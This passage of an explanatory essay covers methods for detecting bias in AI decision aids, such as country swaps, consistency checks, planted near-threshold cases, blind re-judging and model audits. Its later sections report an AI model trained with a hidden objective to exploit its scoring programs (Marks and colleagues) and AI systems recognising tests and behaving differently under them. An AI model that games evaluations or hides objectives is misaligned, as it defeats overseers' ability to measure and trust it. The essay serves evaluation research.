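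Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, reject equal treatment as the standard for countries and instead define bias as the distance between a country's actual characteristics and the model's picture of it. In one test, they asked four models to vote as a permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and compared the answers with the real votes. A model scored +1 if it voted for a draft that the country had opposed, −1 for the reverse, and half a point where one of the two votes was an abstention. The totals showed that the models, when voting as Western members, supported the drafts more than those countries had.

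Another test by Choi and colleagues starts from resolutions that the Council adopted, so none of the five permanent members had voted against them. They told each model that a veto had blocked the resolution and asked who had probably cast it. The models named Russia far more than the other four members. Choi and colleagues treat any concentration of blame as a lean, because no country had vetoed these resolutions. That seems too strict, because once someone accepts that there was a veto, past vetoes are evidence about who cast it, and a sensible analyst wouldn't spread the blame evenly. By Choi and colleagues' own definition, the blame each country receives should be compared with its veto record.

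For a navy, the reference point is the authorised threshold, and the commander has to say whether a vessel's country may affect it. If more of country A's doubtful vessels turn out to be hostile and the commander allows the aid to use that fact, a label that changes when the country is swapped may be correct. The evaluator can then swap only details that the commander has ruled out, such as the captain's religion. For a permitted detail, the evaluator needs data on outcomes to check whether the aid gives it more weight than the actual difference in risk justifies.

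### Swaps that create impossible cases

Some swaps produce impossible cases, such as a submarine from a landlocked country. Tamkin and colleagues dropped templates about children because changing the ages would have produced 90-year-old children, and Jensen and colleagues included a country in a blockade scenario only if it had a navy or access to the sea. But a model trained on a lot of text about the countries involved can still treat a possible case as unusual.

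In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers change when the aggressor and the target swap places. They wrote 61 scenarios of possible war crimes, aggression and similar violations, set in the future with invented place names. Seven models classified each act under the law, rated its severity and defended each side, producing 5,600 pairs of answers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the answers in each pair on five points, including loaded wording and blame, and gave the pair a total score from 0 (no inconsistency) to 15.

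Long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues needed to measure how uneven the models were without politics. They ran the same scenarios with fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and with pairs that have no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were more uneven on countries in conflict or tension than on these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The controls also changed how some scores should be interpreted. GPT-OSS-20B had one of the highest totals, but it also scored 3.75 on the controls, so most of its unevenness was general inconsistency.

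Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, had the largest gap. In 22 per cent of the main pairs, it objected to the premise for one country, for example by calling the events factually wrong, but accepted it for the other. Leaving out the pairs with a rejected premise lowered its score on the main pairs from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the model to accept the hypothetical premise also lowered its score. Part of the apparent lean in its legal analysis therefore came from differences in which premises it accepted as plausible.

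An evaluator shouldn't simply delete such pairs, because a duty officer who gets a full assessment of vessels from A but an objection to the question about vessels from B gets unequal help. The remedy is different from moving a cutoff, though, so the two kinds of unevenness should be reported separately. Abboud and colleagues report them this way. They also had the grader name the favoured country, since a total from 0 to 15 doesn't show which country was favoured.

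Another precaution is to ask each question several times. In the nuclear benchmark, the models answered every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. With answers this variable, a difference between two single answers is weak evidence that the country in the blank mattered, because asking the same question twice could have produced the same difference.

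### Other rules that answers must obey

Swapped pairs are one kind of consistency check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general version for systems whose answers people can't verify. If some questions are related in a known way, their true answers must be related too:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the questions, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for the true answers

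If the model's answers break the rule Q, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. In chess, swapping the two players' positions shouldn't change the evaluation. On a scale from −1 to 1, Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any human player, gave evaluations more than 0.05 apart on 0.4 per cent of 400,000 such pairs. On positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation either, the figure was 20.2 per cent.

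Other rules allow the answer to change, but only in one direction. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made each record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was made worse. A similar test for a radar aid would add a valid identification reply to a doubtful contact, which should never change its label from "not hostile" to "hostile".

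The failures can lean one way. Fluri and colleagues tested a program that predicts whether a court will find a human-rights violation. They reworded the fact to which the program gave most weight, which changed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7 per cent of its "violation" predictions. The total number of changed predictions would not have shown this difference.

Passing a check proves little, since an aid that labelled every contact hostile would pass all the checks for the radar aid. Fixing one inconsistency also doesn't necessarily fix the others. GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite often failed to add up to 100 per cent, and were off by more than 20 points in 10.9 per cent of pairs. Instructing the model to consider both questions together reduced that to 2.9 per cent, but differences of more than 20 points between reworded versions of a question became more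 common, rising from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Similarly, training an aid to pass the country swap might not remove a lean by type of vessel.

### A lean that survives every swap

The original skewed aid, with its cutoff at c = −0.59 for every contact, also passes every swap. It labels 71.6 of 100 close calls hostile whether the vessels are from A or B, and no individual label changes. The swap doesn't detect the lean because it compares the aid with itself, and the lean is present on both sides of the comparison.

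To expose it, the evaluator has to reverse the evidence instead of the country. For each close call, they find or build a partner whose evidence lies equally far on the other side of the authorised threshold. If x is the contact's score and t is the authorised cutoff:

partner's score = 2t − x

One of the two is then above the threshold and the other below it, so an aid that applies the threshold labels exactly one of them hostile. Suppose t is zero, the contact's score is +0.3 and its partner's is −0.3. The skewed aid labels both hostile, because both scores are above −0.59. It does this for every pair whose scores are within 0.59 of zero, or 43 of every 100 close calls, and never labels both "not hostile". Seventeen pairs again give a good chance of detecting the lean.

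The test doesn't require knowing what any contact was, but the evaluator must judge when two pieces of evidence are equally strong, which is hard. A valid reply to an identification request almost proves that a contact is friendly, while silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. If the evaluator's partner cases all look 0.2 of a standard deviation more hostile than they should, even an unbiased aid will label both cases hostile in about 8 pairs out of 100.

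Reversing the question is easier and exposes a different fault. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model whether each of 100 contacts is hostile, and it answers "yes" for 72. The evaluator then asks whether each is harmless, and it again answers "yes" for 72. The model has called at least 44 contacts both hostile and harmless, so much of its apparent lean towards "hostile" is a lean towards "yes". If it instead answers "yes" to the second question for exactly the 28 contacts it hadn't called hostile, the lean doesn't depend on the wording. The evaluator then has to compare the lean with the authorised threshold, because a model can consistently call contacts hostile too readily.

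Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described 79 disputes between two countries and asked models which country had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in answer to the first question and its opponent in answer to the second. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario only if the answer switched countries in at least 70 per cent of their combinations of model and language, and 31 of the 79 passed. When they relaxed the requirement to 50 per cent, 75 passed and the effects were in the same direction, so the main findings didn't depend on the strict filter. But an evaluator who had asked only one of the questions would often have mistaken a response to wording or position for a political preference.

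### Planting cases near the threshold

Airports have long tested their screeners with a method called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the machine then reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can therefore measure how many threats their staff catch even though almost nobody brings a real bomb.

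A navy could mix constructed contacts into its ordinary traffic in the same way, but planting obvious missiles wouldn't reveal a skew, because an aid that leans towards "hostile" would label them all correctly. The evaluator needs contacts close to the authorised threshold, on both sides. The answer key should give each contact the label the threshold requires, regardless of the identity the designer had in mind.

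If the aid always gives the same label to the same evidence, an evaluator can locate its cutoff with a few well-chosen contacts. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the cutoff lies between −1 and +1. They plant a contact at 0, and the skewed aid labels it hostile, so the cutoff must be lower. They then try −0.5 (hostile), −0.75 (not hostile), −0.625 (not hostile) and −0.5625 (hostile). After these five contacts, they know that the cutoff lies between −0.625 and −0.5625, below the cutoff of 0 that the commander authorised. If the aid's labels varied for the same evidence, the evaluator would need to repeat each step several times.

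This test finds a uniform lean, which swapping countries cannot. It also finds any lean on the types of contact that someone thought to plant, but it won't find one that depends on a vessel's shipyard if every planted vessel comes from the same yard. The test takes a lot of work. Specialists have to build each contact and agree on where its evidence lies, the commander has to approve the required labels, and someone must make sure that nobody fires a missile in response to a planted contact.

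When a person is watching the screen, planted cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists have found that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Planting threats makes them more common, so officers may catch a larger share during the test than on an ordinary night. The evaluator can avoid this by running the aid alone on the planted contacts, but then learns nothing about the officers.

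### Asking officers to judge again

Independent re-judging uses real close calls from the records. The evaluator removes the aid's label and the outcome, then asks officers who weren't on duty to apply the authorised threshold. As with swapped pairs, the evaluator counts the disagreements in each direction.

Suppose an officer who is as skilled as the aid, and whose cutoff is at the authorised threshold, re-judges 100 close calls. On average, the skewed aid will have said "hostile" and the officer "not hostile" on 35 of them, and the reverse on 13. The officer is right only 60 per cent of the time, so neither number is a count of the aid's errors, but the difference of about 22 measures the skew. If the officer's mistakes are independent of the aid's, about 79 close calls give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the skew. A post with 20 close calls a month would collect that many in four months.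 If three officers each spent five minutes on every close call, they would need about 20 hours in total.

Using several officers makes the result depend less on one person's habits. The evaluator should compare the aid with each officer separately, because a majority vote would exaggerate any lean they have. The method still can't detect a lean that the officers share, including one they have picked up from the aid. Officers who have never used the aid would make better judges, if any are still available.

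The officers who re-judge a case shouldn't know how it turned out, because officers who know that a vessel was later found full of weapons will tend to think the evidence was stronger than it was. If the evaluator suspects a lean by country, the officers shouldn't see the country either. Abboud and colleagues similarly hid the countries' names from their grading model in a second round. Hiding the names lowered scores for real conflicts by only 0.20 points more than it lowered scores for fictional countries, so the grader's own bias about the countries could explain little of the result.

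### Examining the model

An auditor with access to the developer's files can look for the cause of a lean as well as its effects. For a simple radar aid, the auditor might read the cutoff in the settings and check the data behind the scores. Language models have no such setting, but an auditor can compare versions of the model from different stages of training.

Bladon and Bent did this for seven families of models, comparing the version trained only on large amounts of text with the version its developer then trained to answer users. In English, the first version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no detectable preference for or against China, while the second favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, the later training moved the preference in the direction one might expect from the developer's home country or region. Bladon and Bent can't rule out that the earlier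 versions had preferences that multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. Even so, an auditor with this result would start by asking what the developer rewarded during the later training.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault in a language model without knowing what to look for. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the scoring programs used in its training would rate highly, including exploiting those programs' mistakes. Four teams then audited the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

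This is encouraging for skews that nobody has thought to test for. An auditor searching the training data might notice that almost every hostile vessel in it came from one shipyard, even if no swapped pair had varied the shipyard. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately built one strong objective into their model, and the teams knew there was something to find. A skew may be just a cutoff the developer never reconsidered, and an auditor who found it might still need the commander to say where it should have been set. The search also requires specialists and the developer's cooperation, which a navy would have to secure before buying the aid.

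### When a system recognises the test

Swapped and planted cases are artificial, and an aid may treat them differently from real ones. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. A radar aid could behave differently without anyone intending it, perhaps because the constructed tracks are smoother than real ones.

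Language models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Much more capable models have come out since and may well score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

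A model that can recognise a test when asked about it doesn't necessarily change its answers as a result, but there is some evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests.

If a model recognises both versions of a swapped pair as a test, it might treat them alike only for that reason, and the evaluator would miss a real lean. If it recognises only one, the difference between its answers may look like a lean between countries. The one-sided objections that Abboud and colleagues found may be a mild case of this, since the model treated one version as a mistaken story and the other as a situation to analyse.

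Once a test is published, its questions can end up in a later model's training data. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their 2025 scenarios for this reason. They published all the scenarios for the nuclear benchmark, which lets other researchers check the work but makes the benchmark less useful for testing future models.

One reply is to draw the cases from real logs. The evaluator changes the country in a recorded contact and runs both versions through a copy of the aid. Almost everything in the record is then genuine, including the noise. The changed field can still reveal the test if it conflicts with the rest of the record, as when a vessel registered in country B has a crew speaking country A's language. The evaluator could change the related details too, or use a separate program to try to pick out the altered records. If that program does no better than chance, the aid probably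 can't either, unless the aid is much more capable.

Re-judging avoids the problem because the aid gave its labels during ordinary work, before anyone chose the cases. It can also help check the planted cases. Officers could match planted contacts with real close calls whose evidence seems equally strong. If the aid labels 50 per cent of the planted contacts hostile and 72 per cent of the real ones, either the matching is poor or the aid treats planted contacts differently. About 76 contacts of each kind would be enough to detect a gap of that size.
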